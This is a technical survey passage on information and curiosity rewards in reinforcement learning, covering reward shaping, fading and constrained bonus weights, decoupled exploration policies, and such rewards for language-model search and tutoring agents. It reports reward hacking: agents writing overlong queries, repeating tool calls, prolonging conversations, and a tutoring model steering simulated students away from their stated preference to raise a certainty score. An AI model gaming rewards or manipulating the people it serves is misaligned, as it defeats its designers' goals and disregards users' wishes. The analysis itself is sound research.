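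If the agent keeps the reward it gets for raising a potential that never falls, it can still take detours, but the total loss from them is limited. If it follows the best policy for the combined reward in every episode, its loss in each episode is at most the expected rise in the potential during that episode. The losses over the whole of training therefore add up to no more than the total rise, which is 6 here. Forbes and colleagues' guarantee is stronger within an episode, since it allows no such losses from the first episode on.

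That guarantee can also stop the agent from making a useful visit. In the earlier example with the back door, looking into the room took 4 steps and saved 2 in every later episode. Suppose the door exists with probability ½ and ten episodes remain after this one. Looking then saves 10 steps on average, more than the 4 it takes. An algorithm that maximises the return of a single episode does not count those savings. A bonus that it loses again before the episode ends does not change its decision, but a lasting potential of 6 makes it look.

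If only two more episodes remain, looking saves 2 steps on average, which is less than the 4 it takes, but the agent still enters the room because of the potential of 6. The agent would choose correctly in both cases only if the potential reflected the value of the information, which is 10 in one case and 2 in the other.

Taking back the bonus makes sense when the knowledge is useful only within the episode. If the corridor had a new layout every time, a fresh bonus of 6 would make the agent lose 4 in every episode, indefinitely. The second theorem would not apply, because the agent's knowledge, and therefore the potential, would drop each time the layout changed. In the slot-machine experiment, Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to zero after the tenth pull, when the network could earn nothing more from what it had learned about that machine.

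## Fading, constraining or separating the information reward

A designer can also let the information reward draw the agent off task, but limit how long or how far it does so. The designer can reduce the bonus weight during training, or adjust it based on how well the agent is doing the task. Alternatively, one policy can explore while another learns from the task reward alone.

### Lowering the weight on a schedule

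The simplest method lowers the bonus weight to zero on a fixed schedule, so that the agent eventually maximises only the task reward. Caron and colleagues include such a schedule in their general formula.

Suppose the side room in the corridor gives a bonus of 6 on the first visit in each episode, and the bonus's weight w falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 300 episodes. The detour returns 1 + 6w and the direct route returns 5. An agent that knows both routes therefore takes the detour for the first 100 episodes, until w falls to 2/3, and loses 400 in task return. With a bonus of 40, it would take the detour for 270 episodes. A shorter schedule would reduce the loss, but an agent that has not found the goal by the time w reaches zero no longer has a bonus to help it explore.

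Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, apply the schedule to the agent's choices instead of its rewards. Their method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), keeps two sets of estimates. Q is the return the agent expects from the task, and A is the return it expects from the added reward. When the agent is not exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest value of

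Q + ξA

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent chooses actions using only its task estimates, and it converges to the best policy for the task under the usual conditions for its learning algorithm.

The bonus never enters Q, so the agent has no inflated estimates to unlearn. In the earlier example of a bonus that disappeared, an agent with a single set of estimates made 4 to 41 more detours, depending on how fast it learned. An agent with accurate separate estimates would change its route as soon as ξ fell below 2/3.

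Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES in a 2-by-2 grid with an "expert" that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The agent still learned the best route. With helpful advice, PIES sped up learning slightly in this grid and more clearly in a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, they chose C by testing several values. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good a bonus is cannot choose C this way.

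*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and stop using good advice too soon. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* applied PIES to RND in Montezuma's Revenge, with the weight reaching zero halfway through training. The agent could benefit from the bonus or have the guarantee, but not both at once.

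*ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models with an added reward based on the model's own confidence, compared four schedules for weighting that reward. The best one raised the weight gradually and then lowered it. Schedules that started at full weight led to too much early exploration and worse performance.

### A constraint on task return

Chen and colleagues let the agent's task performance set the weight. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained problem. As before, T(π) is a policy's task return and I(π) its information return. With T\* as the highest possible task return, the problem is to

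maximise T(π) + λI(π), subject to T(π) = T\*

A policy that meets this constraint loses no task return, so the information reward only affects the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. In the corridor, only the direct route qualifies. If steps carried no penalty and there were no discounting, a detour would qualify too, and the agent would take it to collect the bonus.

To solve the problem, Chen and colleagues use its Lagrangian form, which replaces the constraint with a penalty for falling short. The size of the penalty depends on a multiplier α, which cannot be negative:

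minimise over α, maximise over π: T(π) + λI(π) + α[T(π) − T\*]

T\* is the same for every policy, so for a given α the best policy maximises (1 + α)T(π) + λI(π). This is equivalent to using a bonus weight of λ/(1 + α). For example, if the side room gives a one-time bonus of 10, the direct route becomes better than the detour once 4(1 + α) exceeds 10, that is, once α exceeds 1.5.

In a new task T\* is unknown. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its current return instead. It updates the multiplier by

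α ← α − β[T(mixed policy) − T(task policy)]

where the mixed policy is the one trained on both rewards and β is a step size. If the mixed policy does worse at the task, α rises and the bonus counts for less. If it does better, α falls and the bonus counts for more. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and set β to 0.005. A mixed policy that took the detour for a bonus of 10 would fall 4 behind, so each update would raise α by 0.02, and the detour would stop being worthwhile after about 50 updates.

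The two policies take turns collecting data. In one stage, the task policy acts and the program uses its experience to train the mixed policy. In the other, the mixed policy acts and the program uses its experience to train the task policy, which can learn about rewards that the mixed policy discovered. The program switches stages when the current one stops making progress, and it updates α after each stage that trains the mixed policy. Switching after every iteration worked worse, possibly because it left too little time to train each policy.

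This algorithm only approximates the constraint. The task policy may be far from optimal, and if neither policy has found any task reward, the mixed policy meets the approximate constraint whatever it does. The algorithm also estimates each policy's return from the other's experience, which is reliable only when the two behave similarly. The derivation assumes that they are identical at the start of each stage of improving the mixed policy. One value estimate also leaves out α, because the network had trouble keeping up with changes in α.

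### EIPO on a small map and 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with two corridors. The agent received a task reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal at the top. In the bottom corridor, red dots appeared in new places in every episode, so the RND bonus there never ran out. Over five runs, agents with the plain RND bonus did worse than agents with no bonus because the dots distracted them. EIPO did best, slightly ahead of the agents with no bonus, some of which may never have found the goal.

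The multiplier behaved as intended. It fell for about the first 500,000 steps, which made the bonus more important, and levelled off when the agent began to find the task reward. After about a million steps it rose, and the agent concentrated on the task.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and method. They measured the probability that a run with a given method would beat a run trained on the task reward alone, counting a tie as half a win. The probability was 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52) for RND with a fixed weight, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. It was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) for EIPO, which also beat a version of RND whose weight fell on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59.

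The table gives average scores for five of the games.

| Game | Task reward only | RND, fixed weight | RND, fading weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

EIPO prevented the fixed bonus from eliminating most of the agent's score in James Bond, but in Gopher, where the bonus more than doubled the score, EIPO removed the whole gain. Part of EIPO's advantage over plain RND may come from rescaling the task reward, which Chen and colleagues did for EIPO and the fading version but not for plain RND. Rescaling alone slightly improved RND.

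To check whether EIPO gave up performance in hard games to do better in easy ones, Chen and colleagues looked at only the 30 games in which RND beat training on the task reward alone. They divided each method's improvement over random play by the task-only agents' improvement. The average ratio was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND, but nearly all of this came from Montezuma's Revenge, where the task-only agents scored almost nothing. The median ratio is more informative, and it was higher for RND (1.22) than for EIPO (1.13). EIPO therefore kept much of the bonus's benefit in these games, but probably not all of it.

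A designer could instead try several fixed weights for each game. Chen and colleagues tried five in each of six games, from one that made the bonus negligible to one that made it dominate. No single weight worked well in every game. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped greatly in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. EIPO did better than RND even when RND's weight was tuned for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters. In most games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell late in training, just as the score jumped. A schedule that only lowers the bonus could not have increased its weight in this way.

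EIPO's results were weaker with another curiosity measure, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting features of the next screen. Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with ICM on six games without adjusting EIPO's settings. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes brightly when the agent dies, so ICM in effect rewarded dying. EIPO reduced the damage but did not remove it. In Enduro, EIPO could not suppress the bonus enough and did worse than training on the task reward alone.

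The update rule may explain part of this. EIPO limits each change in α to 0.05, so it takes at least 170 updates to reach α = 9, where the effective weight is a tenth of λ. The weight stays above zero for any finite α.

### Learning the task from another policy's experience

If one policy explores and another does the task, the task policy's objective need not include the bonus. Designers then don't have to choose when to fade the bonus, and even a bonus that never runs out can affect the task policy only through the experience that policy learns from.

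*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, by Schäfer and colleagues, trains an exploration policy on the sum of the intrinsic and task rewards. A second policy learns from the same experience but uses only the task reward. After training, designers use only the second policy.

The drawback is that the task policy learns from experience it would not produce. Suppose the exploration policy moves right in only one of 20 visits to a cell, while the task policy would always move right. A common correction weights each action by the probability that the task policy would take it, divided by the probability that the exploration policy would. The one move to the right gets a weight of 20 and the other 19 actions get a weight of zero, so the estimate depends on very little data. If the exploration policy stays in the side room and never reaches the goal,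 no correction can help.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the method in two small environments. DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, only if it moves right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the penalties total 0.01 over the full route. In Hallway, the agent starts some distance to the left of a goal, and there may be more empty cells beyond it. The agent receives 1 for first reaching the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Moving right or standing still carries a penalty of 0.01.

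The table shows task returns averaged over the whole of training, so it reflects both how fast the agents learned and how well they finally performed. All the bonuses are based on visit counts. The two separate policies use different learning algorithms. Actor-critic methods adjust action probabilities directly and need the correction above. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and doesn't need the correction.

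| Environment | No bonus | Bonus added to task reward | Separate policy, actor-critic | Separate policy, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 10 rows | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Hallway, goal 10 away, 10 beyond | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway, goal 20 away, 20 beyond | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
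| Hallway, goal 30 away, 30 beyond | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Separate policies did not reliably raise returns, but they tolerated a wider range of bonus weights and fading rates, especially in DeepSea. In some tasks they also needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents. Q-learning worked in DeepSea but failed in every version of Hallway.

In Hallway, three of the methods that added a bonus to the task reward averaged exactly 0.85, which the step penalty explains. When the goal is 10 cells away, an episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the goal and then moves back and forth beside it earns 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. Staying at the goal would return 1.80, but the agent has to take the penalty for ten steps of standing still before it learns this. Many agents, including some with separate policies, never learned it.

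Schäfer and colleagues also trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone. In the small DeepSea grid, the task policy learned to reach the goal even though the exploration policy never did well at the task. In Hallway, the two policies diverged more and the task policy performed worse. Adding a penalty for differences between the policies made the results more stable.

Such a penalty can also prevent exploration. In their Atari tests, Chen and colleagues included a version of this method that kept the exploration policy close to the task policy. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where plain RND scored 2,280, probably because the task policy had not yet learned anything useful and staying close to it discouraged exploration.

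### Combining the two policies' choices

In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney and colleagues train a task policy only on the task reward and an exploration policy only on a count bonus. Both policies influence every action during training. The agent multiplies the probabilities they give to each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

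Suppose the task policy in the corridor gives probabilities of 0.9 to moving right, 0.05 to moving left and 0.05 to standing still. The exploration policy favours the side room, giving 0.8 to left and 0.1 each to right and standing still. The combined probabilities are about 0.67 for right, 0.30 for left and 0.04 for standing still. The agent mostly heads for the goal but still explores, and it avoids actions to which either policy gives a very low probability. This keeps its experience closer to what the task policy needs.

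The method, called DEEP, also recalculates the bonus each time it reuses stored experience, and it updates the exploration policy more aggressively than the task policy. The exploration policy can therefore adapt quickly as the bonus fades, without disturbing what the agent has learned about the task.

Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one without a bonus and one with a bonus added to the task reward, on four simulated control tasks. Each task had an ordinary version and a harder one with rarer rewards and less varied starting positions. They ran each method eight times. On the ordinary versions, the added bonus clearly lowered performance in two tasks and made little difference in the other two. On the harder versions, it helped in two tasks and hurt in two. DEEP did about as well as the agent without a bonus on the ordinary versions,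 or slightly better, and learned fastest on the harder ones.

Another variant kept two sets of value estimates but trained one policy to maximise their sum. This never did better than adding the bonus to the reward. The benefit of separate estimates therefore depended on also having a policy trained to maximise only the task reward.

When Whitney and colleagues placed a very small goal close to the start, an agent with random exploration found it sooner than DEEP did, because DEEP moved on to cover the rest of the room. Separation also doesn't prevent off-task behaviour during training. A robot that learns in a real building would still waste time in side rooms while it gathers experience, although the policy its designers eventually use would not.

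### A family of policies

*Never Give Up* (2020) extends the idea from two policies to many. One network learns a separate set of action values for each of several bonus weights, including zero:

reward for policy i = task reward + βᵢ × information reward, with β₀ = 0

The policy that gives the bonus zero weight pursues only the task, and the others explore to different degrees. Part of the bonus resets every episode, so it never vanishes and these other policies keep exploring. Two policies would be enough in principle, but a purely task-driven policy and a strongly exploratory one may behave very differently. Adding policies with intermediate weights makes it easier for the network to learn from all of them.

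Even so, policies with neighbouring weights can behave very differently. With a one-time bonus of 6 in the corridor, every policy with a weight below 2/3 should go straight to the goal, and those with higher weights should make the detour.

*Agent57* (2020) builds on this design and also learns which policies in the family to use during training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. In Solaris, it scored 44,200, more than three times the average human score in the earlier table. Agent57 combined several improvements, so its scores do not show how much separating the policies contributed.

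Agent57 also needed a huge amount of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 after one billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. A successor called MEME reached 41,049 after only 200 million frames. In Asteroids, MEME scored 217,587 after 200 million frames, about twice Agent57's score after 90 billion.

### Newer ways to set the weight

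EIPO protects task return and lets exploration vary. Caron and colleagues point out that the usual weighted sum can be seen as doing the opposite, maximising task return while requiring a minimum amount of exploration. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) uses such a constraint to set the weight automatically.

MaxInfoRL adds two bonuses to its agent's estimate of an action's task value, one for varying its actions and one for expected information gain. No fixed target for information gain would suit every task, because the amount available depends on what the agent already knows. MaxInfoRL therefore compares the current policy with a slowly updated copy. The weight on information gain rises when the current policy would gain less information than the copy and falls when it would gain more.

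Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for given weights and bonuses, the updates converge to the best policy for the combined objective, which may not be the best policy for the task. They also prove that the average loss per round approaches zero for a simpler version of the method in slot-machine problems, but they leave the extension to ordinary MDPs for future work.

Some of their experiments show how penalising large actions can undermine EIPO's constraint. They added such a penalty to three simulated control tasks, which made doing nothing a local optimum. A version of EIPO quickly reduced its bonus weight to zero and did poorly. This may be explained by the corridor with an exit at the start. A task policy that has learned only to take the exit returns 0, while a mixed policy that walks to the side room and back before leaving returns −4. Because the mixed policy returns less, EIPO would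 suppress the bonus before the agent had found the goal.

Agents that trained on the information reward alone for the first quarter of training and then switched to the task reward did better than EIPO, although Sukhija and colleagues chose the switching time by hand. MaxInfoRL did best, and it also matched or beat the other methods on standard control tasks, with five runs per setting. These tests used a different learning algorithm from Chen and colleagues' experiments, so they don't show that EIPO would fail in the same way with PPO. MaxInfoRL is slower to run because it has to train several models of the environment to estimate information gain.

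*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) adapts EIPO's constraint to hand-written rewards. Its method, HEPO, requires the final policy to do at least as well at the task as a policy trained on the hand-written reward. This is easier to achieve than matching the best task policy, but it guarantees less. If the comparison policy stood in the side room forever, a policy that took a detour there would still meet the constraint. HEPO also collects experience with both policies in every round, which avoids EIPO's complicated rule for switching between policies.

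*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) starts from a base policy and makes a few updates that increase the information reward. It then adjusts the base policy so that the policy those updates produce earns more task reward.

In its illustration, a policy has two adjustable numbers, whose best values are (0, 0) for the task and (0, −2) for the information reward. If each update moves the policy a fifth of the way towards (0, −2), a base at about (0, 1.13) reaches the task optimum after two updates. The base is not the best policy for the task, so the designer would have to use the updated policy. The illustration also assumes a fixed information reward with a single peak, which is much simpler than a bonus that changes as the agent learns.

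*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that designers still usually use a fixed weight tuned by hand, although the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states. The evidence for automatic methods comes mainly from their developers, and the contrasting results for EIPO show how much the choice of tasks matters.

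## Information rewards and tool costs for language-model agents

A language-model agent does its task by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine. The program that runs the agent adds each tool's output to the transcript, and the model continues from there. An agent trained only on whether its final answer is right may give up too early, so some designers add a reward for gaining information. The agent may then keep searching after it has enough information to answer.

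### Tool calls as steps

The terms used for the corridor carry over directly.

| Term | Search agent | Conversational agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The question and all reasoning, tool calls and results so far | All messages so far |
| Step | A tool call | A turn |
| End of the episode | The final answer | The end of the conversation |
| Task reward | A grade for the answer | A rating of the conversation |
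| Step cost | A penalty per call or per word | A penalty per turn |

The transcript records everything the agent has observed, so a reward for new information can depend on the state alone, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. This stops being true when the transcript grows too long and the program deletes parts of it. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent that keeps all its own reasoning but sees only its five latest tool outputs. They examined 55 test runs in which a deleted output had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had noted the evidence in its reasoning before the deletion. The other 11 runs all had more than 40 tool calls. If evidence is deleted before the agent notes it, repeating the old search would be informative again.

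A fixed penalty per call has to fall within the step-cost window described earlier. Most of the designs below have no such penalty and instead limit the number of calls, for example to 5 searches or 32 steps. Without a penalty, even a tiny bonus on every call gives the agent a reason to keep calling until it reaches the limit.

Several of these methods learn by comparing attempts at the same question, as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does. The program samples a group of attempts and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small bonuses.

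### Confidence in the right answer

A search is useful if it makes the right answer easier to give. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, measure this with the probabilities that the model itself gives to the right answer:

gain = log p(right answer, given the real documents) − average log p(right answer, given random documents)

The three sets of random documents for each search come from searches on other questions, and everything earlier in the transcript stays the same. Liang and colleagues average the logarithms over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words) so that long and short answers are comparable.

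In one example, the agent has to name the father of the founder of modern experimental psychology. It searches for the founder and finds a page on Wilhelm Wundt that also names his father, Maximilian. The right answer's average log-probability per token is −1.82 with this page and −3.54 with random pages, a gain of 1.72. The typical probability of each token therefore rises from about 3% to 16%. A page of surprising but irrelevant facts would earn almost no reward.

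Liang and colleagues note that this is not information gain in the strict sense. It can be negative, and the earlier ceiling on total information does not apply to it. A search that adds nothing can still have a positive gain if it distracts the model less than random documents do. Calculating the gain requires the right answer, so it is possible only during training.

They add the gain, weighted by 0.3, to the advantage of the words in the search query and leave the advantage of the rest of the transcript unchanged. Several adjustments proved important. The table shows how often a small model's answer exactly matched the right one, averaged over seven sets of questions.

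| Version | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0% |
| No limit on extreme gains | 42.0% |
| Gains and losses below 0.5 also count | 41.6% |
| No division by query length | 40.8% |
| No information reward | 40.3% |
| Poor searches penalised in full | 39.1% |

When the gain is not divided by query length, every word in a query receives all of it. A 40-word query then receives five times as much as an 8-word query that finds the same page, and the agent learned to write abnormally long queries.

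Full penalties for poor searches did more harm than leaving out the information reward. The agent searched less and less, because not searching avoided the penalties. The full method therefore multiplies negative gains by 0.1. Some of the penalties would also have been mistaken. When the agent searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, it found a page that gave the right year, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. This slightly lowered the model's confidence in an answer it already knew, so a sensible query had a gain of −0.24.

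The information reward did not make the agent search more overall. On questions that needed one fact, it averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for an earlier agent trained without this reward. On questions that needed several facts, it averaged 2.4, compared with 2.3 for the earlier agent. But the version without the information reward came from a single training run, so differences of a point or so in the table mean little.

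### Rewards for novelty alone

A reward for novelty is the same whether a page is useful or useless. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a novelty bonus on questions in which the answer to one search is needed for the next, such as the nationality of a film's director. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. The agent earned 1 for a right answer and an extra 0.1 if it had retrieved a combination of paragraphs not yet seen in the current batch of training attempts. It could earn the bonus by retrieving distractors, even if its answer was wrong.

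Zhai and colleagues then gave each agent 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions. The original model solved 77 of them at least once. The agent trained without the bonus gained five questions and lost one, for a total of 81. The agent trained with the bonus gained four and lost three, for a total of 78. This three-question difference is too small to show that the bonus did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. One reason may be that the agent trained without the bonus already varied its queries, using about 45 different sequences in 64 attempts at a question, slightly more than the original model.

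Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, combine novelty with usefulness:

utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how much the retrieved evidence helps with the question, and ρ sets the balance. A controller monitors this utility during training, but the agent does not receive it as a reward. After several searches of low utility, the controller sends the agent a message to stop. If recent searches have been useful but the model is still unsure of the right answer when the agent is about to finish, the controller prompts it to search once more. The agent loses some reward if it ignores these messages. They become rarer during training and disappear by the end, so the final agent has no information reward to collect.

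### Effort bonuses for right answers

Nong and colleagues wanted their agent to persist when a search engine missed the relevant page because of a name or spelling. They pay a bonus for tool calls, but only in proportion to the reward for the answer:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × answer reward

The answer reward is 0.9 for a fully correct answer and 0.675, 0.45, 0.225 or 0 for worse ones. With a fully correct answer, each of the first 30 calls therefore adds 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, for a total of 0.135. The 31st call adds nothing:

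after 30 calls: min(0.150, 0.15) × 0.9 = 0.135

after 31 calls: min(0.155, 0.15) × 0.9 = 0.135

The call itself also doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent has a reason to make it if it might improve the answer and no reason to avoid it if it won't. A separate penalty of 0.05 for each detected repetition discourages some useless calls, since it cancels the bonus for about 11 calls.

A wrong answer gets no bonus, and a worse answer never scores higher than a better one, however many calls the agent makes. For example, a mostly correct answer after 30 calls scores 0.675 × 1.15 = 0.776, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls.

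The combined reward can still be higher for a less accurate policy. Suppose every answer is either fully correct or wrong. An agent that makes 5 calls and is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.025 = 0.830 on average. If it makes 30 calls and the longer transcript lowers its accuracy to 81%, it earns 0.81 × 0.9 × 1.15 = 0.838.

The cap limits this loss. Ignoring the other penalties, the combined reward always lies between 1 and 1.15 times the answer reward. The best policy for the combined reward therefore earns at least 1/1.15, or about 87%, of the highest possible answer reward.

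The cap does not limit how strongly the bonus affects training. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly in all 16 attempts of a group, making 10 calls in half of them and 20 in the other half. The rewards are 0.945 and 0.990. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong. On questions the agent already answers reliably, it can therefore end up learning almost entirely from the number of calls.

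The trained agent answered 59.8% of questions correctly on XBench, a set of difficult search questions, compared with 51.1% for the original model. It made an average of 54.9 tool calls per question, far more than the bonus rewards. A version with the same bonus that kept all old tool outputs in its transcript made only 29.5. Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so these results don't show what effect the bonus had.

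### Penalties for redundant calls

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, report that when the main reward is for a correct final answer, tool use can rise sharply during training while accuracy falls, because the agent repeats the same call over and over. They call this reward hacking, but this scheme neither rewards nor penalises a repeated call, so the agent has no direct reason to stop.

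Their remedy uses another language model to label each call as new or redundant. If the answer has the right format, the reward is

right answer: 0.1 + max(1 − ρ, 0.5)

wrong answer: 0.1 + 0.2 × min(1, S/8) + 0.2 × min(1, P/16)

Here ρ is the share of calls that are redundant, S is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and P is the same difference for questions put to web pages. One check of a fact against a second page also counts as new. A correct answer after 20 calls earns 1.1 if no calls are redundant and 0.85 if five are. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.5, so that the agent can learn from a good search even when it fails.

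Every right answer in the correct format earns more than any wrong one, but a more accurate agent can still earn less on average. An agent that makes one search and is right half the time earns an average of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.61. An agent that makes 8 new searches and 16 new page queries but is right only 20% of the time earns an average of 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.62. More searching would rarely reduce accuracy this much, but the example shows that the reward for unsuccessful effort can outweigh a drop of 30 percentage points in accuracy.

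Measuring redundancy as a share of calls also lets an agent raise its reward by making needless calls, as long as they are new. An agent with five redundant calls out of 20 can add ten such calls, which reduces the redundant share from 25% to 17% and raises the reward for a right answer from 0.85 to 0.93.

In the experiment, Singh and colleagues continued training the same agent with either this reward or the ordinary one.

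| Questions | Ordinary reward | Reward with labelled calls |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| FRAMES | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| WebWalker | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Seal0 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| Average length | 5,500 tokens | 14,500 tokens |

Accuracy rose by 4 points on average, but the agent used 9,000 more tokens per question, or roughly 220,000 for each additional right answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of tokens, which neither reward includes.

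### Penalties for learning nothing

A designer can also penalise steps that reveal nothing new, without rewarding steps that do. Dupty, Guo and colleagues took this approach in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). They applied a penalty equal to 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation exactly repeated an earlier one in the same episode. They tested this mainly in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine.

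In ALFWorld, every impossible action produces the same message, "Nothing happens." The first one in an episode is not penalised, because the message is new, but every later one is, even if the action is different. This gives the agent a reason to learn which actions are possible.

The added reward is never positive, so an agent gains nothing by staying in one place or repeating an action to collect it. By the earlier bound, without discounting, the penalty can lower the expected task return by at most 1/40 of the success reward for each repeat that the best task policy would make. For example, if the best way to do a task involves looking into the same cupboard twice and so repeats one observation, the loss is at most 2.5% of the success reward.

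Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps, varying only the penalty, and then tested both on the same 128 episodes.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Average episode length | 37.9 steps | 31.0 steps |
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% |

In one episode, both agents picked up the mug. The agent with the penalty finished in 8 steps, while the other received "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the mug. The results were similar in rooms that neither agent had seen in training. However, each version was trained only once. A penalty weight of 1/10 destabilised training, and a weight of 1/100 made no difference.

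The penalty does not stop an agent from wandering, because it does not apply to new observations, even useless ones. With longer training, the agent succeeded in about 95% of episodes. When it failed, it mostly kept visiting new places until time ran out, whereas an agent trained by another method mostly repeated itself in its failed episodes.

### Learning about a person in conversation

In a conversation, the unknown part of the environment may be the person. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn, a fixed model used the conversation to estimate p, the probability of the student's true preference. The teacher received rewards based on these estimates and a separate reward for conversation quality,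 which did not depend on the student's preference.

Three of the added rewards, before multiplication by a weight of 9, were

accuracy: p − ½ on every turn

change in accuracy: new p − old p

change in log accuracy: log(new p) − log(old p)

Suppose the teacher asks about the preference on the first turn and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The accuracy reward then gives 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 on that turn and on every later one, or 36 over ten turns. The reward for the change in accuracy gives 3.6 only once. The accuracy reward is like the side room that gives a reward on every step, and the other two rewards have the form of potential-based shaping.

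As this predicts, teachers with the accuracy reward learned to prolong conversations, and fewer of their conversations finished within the turn limit, while teachers rewarded for the change in log accuracy did not learn to do this. Wan and colleagues report conversation lengths for only these two rewards. To judge quality and personalisation, they had another language model compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often each teacher beat one trained without an information reward.

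| Added reward | Personalisation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 40.5% |
| Change in accuracy | 75% | 40.3% |
| Change in log accuracy | 74% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | 74% | 33% |
| Certainty | 48% | 64.8% |

Of the two potential-based rewards, the change in log accuracy improved quality, but the change in accuracy lowered it as much as the plain accuracy reward did. A potential-based form removes the incentive to prolong a conversation, but it was evidently not enough to protect quality.

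These rewards also do not meet all the conditions for preserving the best policy, because when the conversation ends, the teacher keeps the potential it has built up. The changes in accuracy add up to the final p minus ½, so with the weight of 9, a teacher who has identified the preference gains up to 4.5 in extra reward. This would have to be subtracted on the last turn to leave the best policy unchanged. The extra reward may explain part of the gain in personalisation, since the reward for quality gave the teacher little reason to find out what the student liked.

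The certainty reward rose with the fixed model's confidence, whether or not the model was right. The teacher learned to make students look as though they preferred hands-on activities. In one conversation, the student asked for stories, and the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and proposed experiments. This teacher won only 0.5% of comparisons on personalisation with students who preferred stories, but 96% with the others. It still scored high for quality, which shows that the quality measure depended little on the student's wishes.

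The information-gain reward measured the size of each change in the fixed model's estimates. With exact Bayesian beliefs and two equally likely preferences, a teacher could gain at most 0.69 nats in total on average. But the fixed model does not update by Bayes' rule, and a single swing in its estimate from 0.9 to 0.1 would add 1.76 nats. A teacher could therefore get more reward by sending mixed signals than by establishing which preference was correct. Wan and colleagues do not report whether this happened. Of the teachers with an information reward, the information-gain teacher did worst on quality against the teacher without one, but it beat both the accuracy teacher and the change-in-accuracy teacher in about 58% of direct comparisons.

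### Too much searching or too little

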